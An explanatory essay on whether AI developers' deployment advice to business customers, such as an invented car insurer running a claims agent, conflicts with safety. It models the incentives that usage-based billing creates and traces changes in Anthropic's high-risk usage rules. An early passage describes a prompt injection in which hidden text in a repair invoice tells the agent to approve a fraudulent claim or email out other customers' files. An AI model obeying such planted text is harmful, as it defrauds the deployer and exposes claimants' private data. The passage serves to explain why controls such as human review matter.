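# When an AI developer's deployment advice conflicts with its customers' safety

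## Who advises whom when a company deploys an AI model

Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. These developers sell access to other businesses, called deployers, which use the models to answer their own customers' questions, write software or process paperwork. The deployer is the developer's customer and chooses what job the model does.

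Developers also give their customers deployment advice about how to run the models, such as what not to use them for, when a person should check the output, and how much access to grant. Much of this advice concerns safety controls, which are steps that lower the chance or the size of a harm, such as human review, testing, restricted permissions or a way to undo an action. Controls can take time and money or limit how the customer uses the model, and this burden is called friction. A developer earns more when customers deploy quickly and widely, so it has a reason to keep friction low, possibly even where a control's benefits outweigh the friction. But some controls achieve nothing, and advice to drop them helps the customer. Telling good advice from bad requires knowing who the parties are, what each of them knows, and what counts as advice.

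### An insurer and its claims agent

Suppose a car insurer deploys an agent to handle claims. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending email or making purchases. This one takes the customer's accident report, reads the photographs and repair estimate, checks them against the policy, decides whether to pay, and sends either the money or a letter of refusal.

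The insurer is invented, but real firms have begun using AI for parts of the same work. In February 2026 Travelers, a large American insurer, launched a voice agent that runs on OpenAI's models. It began with customers phoning to file auto damage claims, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). In June OpenAI (2026) reported that Travelers had expanded the agent from eight states to the whole country within two months, and that 85–90% of the customers who used it completed their filing through AI. OpenAI was promoting its own product, and the figure doesn't show whether the filings were correct. The agent also has a narrower job than the invented one. OpenAI describes it as answering questions, gathering details and submitting claims, not deciding who gets paid.

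*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists what an agent adds to an ordinary language model. The business sets a goal, but the agent picks the means and can change them along the way. It can use software tools and other AI systems, and it can act directly on the outside world, including by making payments. An insurer that tells its agent to settle valid claims quickly has therefore chosen the goal but not the steps, some of which it may not expect.

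An agent that reads documents from strangers is also open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the material to make the model follow their instructions. A fraudster might add a line to a repair invoice, in white letters on a white page, ordering the model to approve the claim or to email out other customers' files. Because the insurer's instructions and the invoice both reach the model as text, the model may follow the fraudster's instructions instead of the insurer's.

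The obvious safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who reviews an output or action before it takes effect and can change or stop it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* describes this arrangement at the reinsurer Swiss Re, where AI helps with claims and people keep the authority to decide. A signature alone is not enough, and for high-risk decisions about individuals, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a reviewer with the training or experience to judge the output and the authority to change it. Reed and colleagues warn that even qualified reviewers can start rubber-stamping. A person who has to approve many routine actions tends to pay less attention to each, a decline called approval fatigue.

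### What each party knows and controls

Between the company that trained the model and the driver with the dented car there may be several other firms.

| Party | In the insurer's case | Knows best | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | How the model fails, in tests and across many customers | Training, built-in safeguards, defaults, usage policy |
| Cloud platform | The computing company that hosts the model | The infrastructure and the volume of use | Hosting, accounts, logging tools |
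| Application builder | A software firm that sells a claims product | How model, instructions and tools fit together | The agent's instructions and connections |
| Deployer | The insurer | Its claims, its data and what a mistake costs | Permissions, payment limits, human review |
| Affected person | The claimant, or the other driver | What happened in the accident | Little beyond the evidence they send in and any appeal |

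In practice, the number of companies in the chain varies. Travelers connected OpenAI's models to its own claims systems, so it did much of the application builder's work itself, while other deployers buy through two or three intermediaries. The meaning of "deployer" also varies. Reed and colleagues use it for the firm in the middle, but under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, which is the sense that fits the insurer.

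Reed and colleagues argue that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how a given customer will use them, while the business at the end of the chain understands the use and the stakes but may never hear of the failure modes. Suppose a developer finds that its model misreads one handwritten date in two hundred and considers this a small defect. An insurer using the model knows that its policies exclude accidents that a customer reports late, so a misread date can lead it to refuse a valid claim. Only someone who knows both facts would think to add a check on dates.

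Information about a model's risks stays divided among the firms involved for several reasons. Firms treat what they know about risks as commercially confidential, or do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when components are combined. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes this point about developers, who cannot fully anticipate what will go wrong once a customer has given the model particular tools in a particular setting, so some risk management has to happen after deployment. Developers also cannot always see how customers use their models. Under its March 2024 terms for customers who reached its Claude models through Google's cloud, Anthropic received usage data, such as the volume of use, that excluded the customer's content (Anthropic, 2024). On terms like those, it would see that an insurer was using the model heavily, but not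 that the insurer was refusing valid claims.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) sensibly proposes that each organisation take on the risk tasks for which it has the information or the capability, especially where it has much more of either than the others in the chain. Cloud companies already split security tasks with their customers in a similar way. But the parties' interests conflict with this rule. *Responsibility for AI* (Norhashim, 2026), a record of a 2023 roundtable in Singapore, describes developers who want to sell their models without significant liability for what deployers do with them, and deployers who want no liability for what they cannot control. Gardhouse and colleagues add that American software vendors have at times shifted risk management onto users who lacked the practical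 means to do it.

EU lawmakers adopted a partial remedy in June 2026. If a business changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk under the AI Act, the original provider must tell that business about the system's known limitations and failure modes. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Where no such rule applies, the insurer depends on what the developer chooses to tell it.

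### The forms of advice, and which of them bind

The usage policy has the most legal force. It sets out what customers may do with a model and which safeguards they must add. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes the policy part of the contract and lets the company suspend a customer that breaks it. The policy also covers customers who buy through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller, so the insurer cannot avoid it by buying through one.

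Some developers require customers to follow their technical documentation, the reference material on how to connect to a model and configure it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require business customers to use its programming interface only in accordance with the documentation. Anthropic names five documents as part of its contract, including the usage policy and the price list. Technical documentation is not one of them, though the company can add other documents by reference.

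Deployment guides and system cards are also missing from that list. A guide recommends how to plan, build and launch a system. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, test results and risks. Barrett and colleagues recommend using these cards to pass risk information down the chain. An insurer that ignores either one breaks no promise unless its own contract provides otherwise.

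A default setting, which is how a product behaves until somebody changes it, is a form of implicit advice. If the claims agent arrives with payments switched on and human approval switched off, many customers will take that as the normal arrangement. Customers may change a default, but they can lose legal protection by doing so. OpenAI promises to cover certain intellectual property claims against its business customers, but not if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

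Advice can also come from a forward deployed engineer, who works for the developer inside the customer's organisation to build and launch the customer's AI systems. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to place such engineers with customers (OpenAI, 2026). Axios reported in July that a second acquisition expands their number to hundreds (*OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026). OpenAI's advertisement for the job in London, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, puts them in charge of scoping, system design, construction and rollout, and measures their success partly by adoption in production.

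This engineer's in-person suggestions may shape the insurer's agent more than any document, but they probably have the least legal standing of all. Under Anthropic's standard terms, for instance, the written contract replaces every other understanding about the services, and the customer can change it only with a document that both sides sign. A separate contract for the engineer's work could change that.

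A binding term can still give the insurer little practical guidance. OpenAI makes users of its personal agents (called dots) and related features responsible for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Anthropic also leaves its customers to decide where human review is appropriate, although its usage policy limits that discretion for high-risk decisions. The insurer would have to learn from a guide or an engineer how many refusals to check and what to look for.

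### Whose safety is at stake

If a planted instruction makes the agent pay a fake invoice, the insurer loses money. It may also lose data or the use of its systems. These losses would harm the customer itself, so the insurer has a strong reason to guard against them once it knows about the danger.

The agent can also harm people who never dealt with the developer. An affected person is anyone a deployment harms or helps who has no contract with the developer, such as the claimant or the other driver in the collision. Sometimes a failure harms both the insurer and the affected person, as when the agent leaks medical records from a claim file. But when the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant goes unpaid and the insurer keeps the money unless a complaint, a regulator or a court makes it pay.

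Anthropic's rules on human review follow this divide closely. Its policy treats deciding insurance claims as high-risk, so a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before the insurer refuses a claim or pays only part of it. Where the law allows, the insurer may pay a claim in full without review. A mistaken payment costs the insurer money, and Anthropic leaves the insurer to manage that risk.

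### A test for conflict

Advice conflicts with customer safety when all of these conditions hold:

1. A safety control would prevent more expected harm than it costs the customer.
2. The developer knows this, or could readily know it.
3. The advice omits the control, discourages it or plays it down.

"Customer safety" here covers both the customer's own losses and the harm that its deployment does to other people. Whether advice conflicts with customer safety does not depend on the developer's motive, since a developer may give conflicted advice out of carelessness, and one with a strong commercial motive may still give good advice.

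The comparison of harm and cost is simple arithmetic, at least on paper. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the agent gets wrong, *h* the average harm of a wrong decision, *d* the share of errors that the control catches and *c* the cost of applying it once. The control is worth having when

*e* × *d* × *h* > *c*.

In an invented example, 2% of the agent's refusals are wrong, each wrongful refusal costs a claimant $5,000, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors at $10 per review. Each review then prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60 of expected harm, six times its cost. If the same reviewer checks payments in full, of which only 0.1% are wrong, the benefit falls to $3 per review, less than the $10 cost. A developer that advised the insurer to stop reviewing full payments would be removing friction without any conflict, but the same advice about refusals would meet the first condition.

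The result is sensitive to *d*. If the reviewers of refusals get tired and catch only 5% of errors, the benefit drops from $60 to $5, which is less than the review costs. With these numbers, the review breaks even at a catch rate of 10%. So a developer can argue in good faith against human review if it has evidence that the reviewers catch almost nothing, and a better control might then replace them.

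The $60 also goes entirely to claimants. If the insurer reviews refusals, it pays for the reviewers and then pays more claims. Advice to skip the review could therefore suit the insurer as well as the developer. The claimants' loss still counts as harm because the insurer owed them that money.

What a developer could readily know depends on how closely it works with the customer. Someone writing a public guide knows that agents which read strangers' documents face prompt injection, but doesn't know what a wrongful refusal costs a particular insurer. An engineer who has spent three months designing that insurer's claims system can find out by asking. Silence about that cost may therefore be excusable in the guide but a conflict when it comes from the engineer. The words "could readily know" are meant to ensure that a developer gains nothing by declining to look. Reed and colleagues describe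 the temptation not to look among regulated firms, whose careful monitoring produces evidence of their own responsibility.

Omissions are the hardest part to judge, because no guide can mention every control. It makes sense to read all of a developer's advice together. If a guide doesn't mention the review of refused claims, the omission matters less when the developer's usage policy requires that review. But an engineer who tells the insurer that nobody follows that rule has still played the control down.

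## Why a developer may gain from playing down safety controls

A developer can give conflicted advice through carelessness alone, but it is more troubling when the developer profits from leaving a control out. This can happen because a slower or more restricted agent uses the model less, so the developer bears part of the cost of including a control, while most of the harm from omitting it falls on the customer.

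### The incentive in numbers

Suppose the insurer spends $1 million a year on the model behind its claims agent, and has a 4% chance each year of losing $10 million to criminals who plant instructions in repair invoices. The insurer could require a person to approve every payment to a new payee. Assume for simplicity that this would stop the fraud entirely.

Let *h* be the total expected harm that the control prevents in a year, after accounting for the error rate and the catch rate, and let *c* be the control's total cost to the customer over that year. Here *h* is 4% of $10 million, or $400,000, and *c* is $150,000, which covers the reviewers and the delays. The customer wants a control whenever *h* > *c*, so the insurer should want this one.

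The developer does a different sum. With approvals in place, the insurer gives the agent less work and spends 20% less on the model. If half of that $200,000 was margin, meaning revenue left over after the cost of running the model, the developer loses $100,000 a year. Call this loss *m*. On the other side are the share of the harm that the developer would have to pay for itself, λ (lambda), and the future business it can expect to lose after an incident, *r*. A developer that cared only about profit would recommend the control when

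λ*h* + *r* > *m*.

If λ is 5% and the insurer would stay whatever happened, the control saves the developer $20,000 but costs it $100,000, so the developer advises against the control. The advice changes only when λ reaches 25%, and contracts can keep λ well below that. For instance, a liability cap of one year's fees would limit the developer's share of a $10 million loss to 10%.

Now suppose that the insurer would leave after a fraud, and that its account is worth $3 million in future margin. A 4% chance of losing $3 million adds $120,000 to the developer's expected loss, bringing it to $140,000, and recommending the control becomes profitable. But the insurer would leave only if it traced the failure to the developer, and it could equally blame its own staff or the software firm that built the claims product. With a 5% share of the harm, the developer gains from good advice only if the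 insurer would trace the failure to the developer at least two times in three.

The result also depends on how the customer pays and on the kind of control.

| Situation | Harm the developer avoids paying for | Future business it expects to save | Margin it loses | Profitable advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer stays after an incident | $20,000 | $0 | $100,000 | Skip the control |
| Customer always blames the developer and leaves | $20,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | Adopt it |
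| Customer does so half the time | $20,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | Skip it |
| Customer has committed to pay $1 million regardless of use | $20,000 | $0 | −$100,000 (a gain) | Adopt it |
| Control is a second model that raises spending by 10% | $20,000 | $0 | −$50,000 (a gain) | Adopt it |

A customer with a fixed commitment pays the same when it uses less, and the developer saves the cost of running the model, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. A second model that checks the first one's work brings in extra revenue. Billing by use therefore gives a developer a reason to prefer controls that consume more of its product over those that hold work back, such as human approval or narrow permissions, but not a reason to oppose safety controls in general.

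### When several parties could prevent the loss

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), the economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the standard theory of accidents that more than one party can prevent. In his model, an injurer and a victim can each spend money on precautions. Ideally, each keeps adding precautions until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. An injurer that never has to pay for the harm has no financial reason to take care, and neither does a victim who is always compensated in full.

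Splitting the loss in fixed shares doesn't solve this, because each party then considers only its own share of the harm. A developer that bears 5% of the harm will give up $1 only if doing so prevents at least $20 of harm. Recommending approvals costs the developer in the example $100,000, so if no future business were at stake, expected fraud losses would have to reach $2 million a year before the developer gained by recommending them.

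A negligence rule avoids the dilution. The injurer pays the whole loss, but only if it took less care than the law required. The injurer therefore meets the standard, and the victim also takes care because it expects to bear any loss that still occurs. Such a rule for advice would make the developer pay the full loss if it steered the insurer away from a control that it knew was worthwhile. Bad advice would then save the developer $100,000 but expose it to $400,000 in expected damages. The insurer would still have a reason to run its approvals properly. Negligence would be hard to prove, however, because a court would have to establish what the developer knew about the insurer's risks and what its engineer said in a meeting.

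Liability also deters less when the harm is larger than the injurer can pay, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Insurance can raise the amount a company is able to pay, but only up to a limit. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. A $10 million fraud is far smaller than that, and for ordinary business losses the developer's share depends much more on contracts and courts than on what it could afford.

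Now suppose the control would prevent wrongful refusals, and $300,000 of the $400,000 expected loss would fall on claimants who never recover it, rather than on the insurer. The insurer's expected loss is then $100,000, less than the $150,000 cost of the control, so both firms would gain from skipping it. Claimants are in a worse position than the victims in Shavell's model because they can do almost nothing to prevent the error. The firms will consider claimants' losses only if someone makes one of them pay, or if one of them cares about claimants for other reasons.

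### How much a customer can learn from a biased adviser

The insurer knows that the developer sells by the unit and can discount its advice accordingly. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses how much an expert in this position can convey through what economists call cheap talk, which costs nothing and which the client cannot check.

In their best-known example, the expert knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The client wants to choose an action that matches the number, but the expert would prefer an action that is higher by a fixed bias, *b*. Because the client would distrust a precise figure, the expert can credibly report only a rough range. The number of ranges it can distinguish, *N*, must satisfy

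2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

An expert with a bias of 0.1 can convey only whether the value is below or above 0.3. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the client learns nothing.

The insurer's decision is simpler because it either adopts the control or does not. Suppose the developer knows *h*, the insurer considers every value from zero to $1 million equally likely, and no future business is at stake. A developer that bears 5% of the harm would advise against the control at every value in that range. An insurer that understands this learns nothing from the advice, so it uses the average of that range, $500,000, and adopts the control.

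If the developer bore half of the harm, it would advise against the control only when *h* was below $200,000. In those cases *h* averages $100,000, which is less than the control costs, so the insurer would gain by following the advice. With these numbers, the developer's advice against a control is worth following only if the developer bears at least a third of the harm. At two thirds, its interests match the customer's exactly. Above two thirds, it starts to recommend controls that cost the customer more than they save.

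A sceptical insurer avoids the worst outcome but pays for some controls it doesn't need, and the developer loses revenue that believable advice would have preserved. A developer might therefore gain from accepting more liability. A trusting insurer fares worse because, in the original example, it skips a control that would have prevented $250,000 more harm each year than it cost.

The same reasoning makes advice more credible when a developer recommends a control that reduces its own sales, even though it bears little of the harm. Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person review refused insurance claims is an example, since the rule probably slows some of the use that Anthropic charges for.

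When losses are rare, customers also mostly cannot learn from experience which developers give good advice. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after buying it. Car repair is a standard example, because a driver whose car runs well does not know whether it needed the new part. Advice about safety controls is similar. An insurer that skips the approvals has a 96% chance of avoiding the fraud in any one year and about a 66% chance of avoiding it for ten years, so bad advice will usually look like good advice. A developer with a thousand similar customers would expect about 40 of them to suffer the fraud each year, so it could learn that the advice was bad much sooner than any one customer, provided that customers reported their losses.

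Pricing can remove the developer's incentive to play down safety controls. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) reviews the theory of credence goods and shows that an expert has no reason to mislead when every treatment earns it the same margin. Under billing by use, the developer in the example earns $500,000 from the insurer without the approvals and $400,000 with them. If it charged $100,000 more for a deployment with approvals, it would have no financial reason to prefer either, and the insurer would still be $150,000 better off with the approvals. This arrangement requires the insurer to know already that it should pay for honest advice.

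### What happened in other advice markets

American real-estate agents have an incentive close to the one in the model. An agent who tells a client to wait for a better offer does more work but keeps only a percent or two of any increase in the price. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), tested whether this affects sales. They used records of nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area, about 3,300 of them by agents selling their own homes. After allowing for differences between the houses, they found that agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more than clients' homes and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

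On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price gets about $170 of that, which hardly pays for another week of showings. The gap could instead arise because agents own better houses in ways that the records miss, or because they are more patient sellers. But it was larger where agents had a greater advantage in information, which fits the explanation that they give their clients worse advice than they give themselves.

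*Physicians Treating Physicians* (2016), by Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi, examines what happens in medicine when the client is also an expert. It compares mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who were not. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean section, and their choice of hospital and obstetrician explained only about a quarter of the gap. Across different payment arrangements in California, financial incentives had a large effect on the caesarean rate among other mothers but little effect among the doctors.

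Deployers also vary in how well they can judge advice. A large insurer with its own security engineers can judge a recommendation about payment approvals much as a doctor can judge a recommendation for surgery, while a small firm buying its first agent is more like an ordinary patient. If the pattern holds for AI, the developer's incentive would most harm customers who cannot check the advice. However, neither study measured advice about AI, and both inferred the quality of advice from what clients did.

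### How developers charge, and what they count

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers who paid according to how much they used (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Developers usually measure this use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The example is realistic for many customers, since 11,900 of them spend more than $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

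The 50% margin in the example may be too low. Serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion over the same six months, about 15% of its revenue. If the developer in the example had an 85% margin, the approvals would cost it $170,000 a year in lost profit, and its share of the harm would have to reach 42.5% before that share alone made good advice profitable. The account it risked losing would also be worth more. Anthropic has also committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in future years, and Kahn notes that it owes much of this however little customers use, so it may save very little when a customer cuts back.

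A developer's incentive to play down safety controls should be weakest when computing power is scarce and strongest when data centres stand idle. During a shortage, the developer loses almost nothing when one insurer slows its agent down, because it can sell the freed capacity to another customer. Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that it has underestimated its computing needs in the past, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Demand is also growing quickly at its main rival, OpenAI, where business users' requests to large reasoning models tripled in seven months, according to *The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026).

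The developer's incentive also depends on the form of the contract. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes under agreements that let customers use less or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that the company has been moving business customers to multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in return for a fixed minimum spend. A customer that stays below its minimum is like the insurer with the fixed commitment, whose approvals cost the developer nothing until renewal. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous six months, so such deals covered far less than the whole business.

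Developers and their customers have sharply different interests in spending limits. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) quotes an AI consultant as saying that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The anecdote is second-hand and the company is unnamed. Still, when a developer bills by use, a customer's runaway agent brings in revenue unless the customer complains, gets a refund or leaves.

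OpenAI publishes a measure of use that could directly influence its customers' choices. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's business customers by output tokens per active user, the amount of text its models generate for each person using them. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". In June 2026 the frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the typical ones, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI announced this result in August and used it again on September 1 to introduce advice to business leaders.

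The comparison offers less guidance on how to succeed than the label "frontier" implies. OpenAI sorted firms by tokens per user and then compared their tokens per user, so the top group was certain to have the higher figure. The gap's growth since January shows how unevenly businesses use AI, but it doesn't show that the heaviest users earn more or make fewer mistakes. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the August announcement, describes the figure as a proxy for depth of use.

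OpenAI nonetheless describes typical firms as having "meaningful room to deepen adoption", and offers customers a report on how they compare. An insurer that added payment approvals and cut its use by 20% would rank lower, even if the approvals prevented $400,000 of expected losses. A manager who has to explain the lower rank to a board could feel some pressure to remove the approvals.

OpenAI's written advice is better than the "8.3 times" figure it accompanies. OpenAI reports that frontier firms set clear rules for what their agents can access, when they can act and how people review higher-risk decisions. Its September advice, *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (2026), tells leaders to specify where an agent must stop for human review and to judge a project by results such as quality, cost and risk, which it explicitly separates from the volume of output.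 A developer trying to make controls look optional would be unlikely to write this, but a reader who remembers only the figure will miss it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's S-1 connects commercial pressure to safety more openly than its marketing is likely to. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the computing it has ordered. It also said its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop, test and introduce matching safety measures. Mills reads this as a tension that will grow under pressure from public shareholders.

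Mills reports that one of the filing's warnings is that the pace of autonomous work alone could exceed what human reviewers can monitor. A customer who asks whether people should approve an agent's actions would want to know this. The warning could support either slowing the agent down or replacing the reviewers with something faster, and the developer earns more from the second.

Besides the limits of insurance, Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. According to Nolan, the dispute began after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models. If customers did win stronger protection, the developer would bear more of any loss and have more reason to prevent one.

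Risk factors are weak evidence of what a company expects. Lawyers draft them broadly because investors can sue over an omitted danger but seldom over a listed one that never materialised. The risk factors show that Anthropic recognises these pressures, but not whether the pressures have affected its advice to any customer. The filing may also understate the company's caution. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, argues in a close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

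### Reasons to recommend controls anyway

In the model, the risk of losing future business is the developer's main financial reason not to play down controls, and for most large accounts it should matter more than direct liability. The insurer's $3 million account is worth 30 times the margin that the developer would lose in a year of approvals. A conspicuous failure could also put off uninvolved customers. If one public incident cost the developer ten accounts of this size, the expected loss would be $1.2 million a year, and recommending the control would be more profitable than playing it down even if buyers blamed the developer only one time in ten.

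Reputation protects buyers only if they learn who was at fault, and experiments suggest this is a serious limitation. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had participants trade as experts and customers in a laboratory market where only the expert knew how serious the customer's problem was. Making experts liable for inadequate treatment greatly improved the results, but letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before made little difference. Companies with lawyers, consultants and a trade press probably learn more than laboratory participants do, but the failures they can learn from are also rarer.

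Some buyers insist on controls. If the insurer's regulator or board would block the claims agent unless a person approved its payments, the insurer would spend $800,000 a year with the approvals and nothing without them. At a 50% margin, recommending the approvals is then worth $400,000 a year to the developer. Even when no one requires a control, it can lead to more use over time, because an insurer that can catch and reverse mistakes may trust the agent with larger claims. In the model, the 20% fall in spending would then be temporary.

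Developers already accept lower revenue per task in the hope of winning more tasks. Anthropic told investors that its Claude Opus 5.5 model cut customers' costs per task by about 40% from the previous version's. According to Rijo, it also presents safety as a reason to buy, explaining in the S-1 that Claude follows written rules about safety and honesty. A company that sells its product as safe has more to lose if its advice turns out to be reckless.

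Customers do not always reward caution, though, and may press a developer to loosen its controls. Refusals annoy customers, who usually cannot see the harm a refusal prevents. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about how often the models refused requests. These were safeguards in the models, not advice about deployment, and some of the refusals may have protected nobody.

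Anthropic's legal form is another kind of counterweight. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Those people could include claimants. In the model, a developer that voluntarily counted each dollar of harm to others as a 25-cent loss to itself would behave as if λ were 25%, regardless of its contracts. But the duty to balance these interests does not set such a figure, so the directors largely decide how much weight to give claimants.

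### Why an incentive is not proof

The model gives the conditions under which a developer would gain from bad advice, but a company that meets them may still not give it. The people who write a usage policy, sell a contract and build a customer's agent work under different pressures, and perhaps no one compares λ*h* + *r* with *m*. For example, an engineer from the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls, may care about a successful launch this quarter, while a lawyer at OpenAI may worry about a lawsuit in three years.

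The inputs are also uncertain. Anthropic's revenue and computing costs are public, but nobody outside a particular deployment is likely to know how much a control would reduce use, how much harm it would prevent or whom the customer would blame. Small changes in these can reverse the answer. If the approvals reduced the insurer's spending by 3% instead of 20%, the developer would lose only $15,000 of margin, and its 5% share of the harm would be enough to make it recommend the approvals.

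Customers also can't infer the developer's motive from the advice alone. A developer that tells the insurer to drop its approvals may be protecting revenue, but if tired reviewers catch almost nothing, an honest developer would give the same advice.

Better evidence would come from comparing cases where the incentive differs but the risk is the same. If a developer's engineers recommended human approval more often to customers with fixed commitments than to similar customers who pay by use, revenue would be a likely explanation. Levitt and Syverson's method for studying estate agents would also work here, since developers run AI agents on their own code, finances and internal data. An auditor could compare the approvals and permissions a developer sets for those agents with those it recommends to customers doing similar work.

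## Usage policies and the safeguards they require

A usage policy is the part of a developer's advice that a customer has to follow. Anthropic keeps old versions of its usage policy online, so anyone can check whether the required safeguards have weakened as its sales to businesses have grown.

The current policy first prohibits certain uses of Claude for everyone, such as designing weapons, breaking into computers without permission or tracking people without their consent. It then sets extra requirements for uses that could seriously affect a person's health, money, legal rights or access to services, including the insurer's claims agent. A few further rules cover particular products. If the agent writes to claimants, the insurer must tell them that they are dealing with AI. The insurer must also make sure that what the agent does with its tools complies with the policy.

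Anthropic's safeguards team monitors how customers use the models and may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end its access. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that the previous version of the usage policy allowed these penalties when Anthropic learned of a violation, whereas suspicion is now enough. An insurer that relies on the agent to handle claims could therefore lose the agent before anyone has established a breach. A breach may also affect an indemnity, which is a promise to pay certain third-party claims.

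Separately, filters built into Anthropic's products block some requests as they arrive. A block does not by itself mean that the customer broke a rule. Customers doing legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for adjusted filters.

### How the high-risk rules changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from that September, banned businesses from using Claude to make automated decisions about who got a loan, a job or a home. A business that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional review the advice first, and had to tell its customers that it was using Anthropic's services. The policy did not mention insurance, so an insurer could have let Claude refuse claims without a reviewer, provided it broke none of the general rules, such as the one against discriminatory practices.

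In June 2024 Anthropic replaced these provisions with seven high-risk categories: law, healthcare, insurance (including claims processing), finance, employment and housing, academic testing, and journalism that a business generates and publishes automatically. Anthropic chose them because they posed "an elevated risk of harm", according to its *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*. In these categories, a business had to have a qualified professional review any advice, recommendation or subjective decision that directly affected an individual, and had to disclose that Anthropic's services had helped inform it.

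This change moved lenders' and employers' uses from banned to allowed with review, but it may have made little difference to an employer that already had a recruiter check every rejection. The 2023 ban covered only automated decisions, and a decision that a professional reviews is arguably not automated. The 2024 rules were clearly stricter for the insurer.

The next version took effect in September 2025. Anthropic announced it in *Usage policy update* (2025), noting that more enterprises were using Claude and clarifying that the high-risk requirements applied when outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". The policy itself applied to businesses more broadly than this suggests. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause on review in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*. The clause still covered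 decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers".

The difference matters for people who are not anyone's consumers, such as job applicants or the other driver in a collision. A firm that sold CV-screening software to employers could have read the announcement and concluded that its product needed no reviewer, while a rejected applicant could have cited the clause to argue that it did.

The duty to disclose became narrower in 2025. Under the clause ConductAtlas reproduces, it applied only if the business presented the model's output directly to the person. If a claims handler read Claude's recommendation and wrote the refusal letter herself, the insurer apparently no longer had to mention AI.

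The current text took effect on November 12, 2026, and no longer applies only to consumer-facing uses. It covers anyone who uses Claude to make what Anthropic calls a "High-risk AI Recommendation" in any of eleven areas: law, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. The disclosure duty is broad again, covering anyone subject to a decision based on such a recommendation, regardless of who writes the letter.

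| In force from | Loans, jobs and homes | Refusing an insurance claim | Telling the person about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Ban on automated decisions | No specific rule | Duty for legal, medical and financial advice |
| June 2024 | Review by a professional | Review by a professional | Duty whenever AI informed a high-risk decision |
| September 2025 | Review by a professional, with doubt about dealings between businesses | The same | Duty only if the person sees the model's output |
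| November 2026 | Review by a qualified person | Review by a qualified person, except for full payments | Duty whenever the decision rests on an AI recommendation |

### What the current rules require

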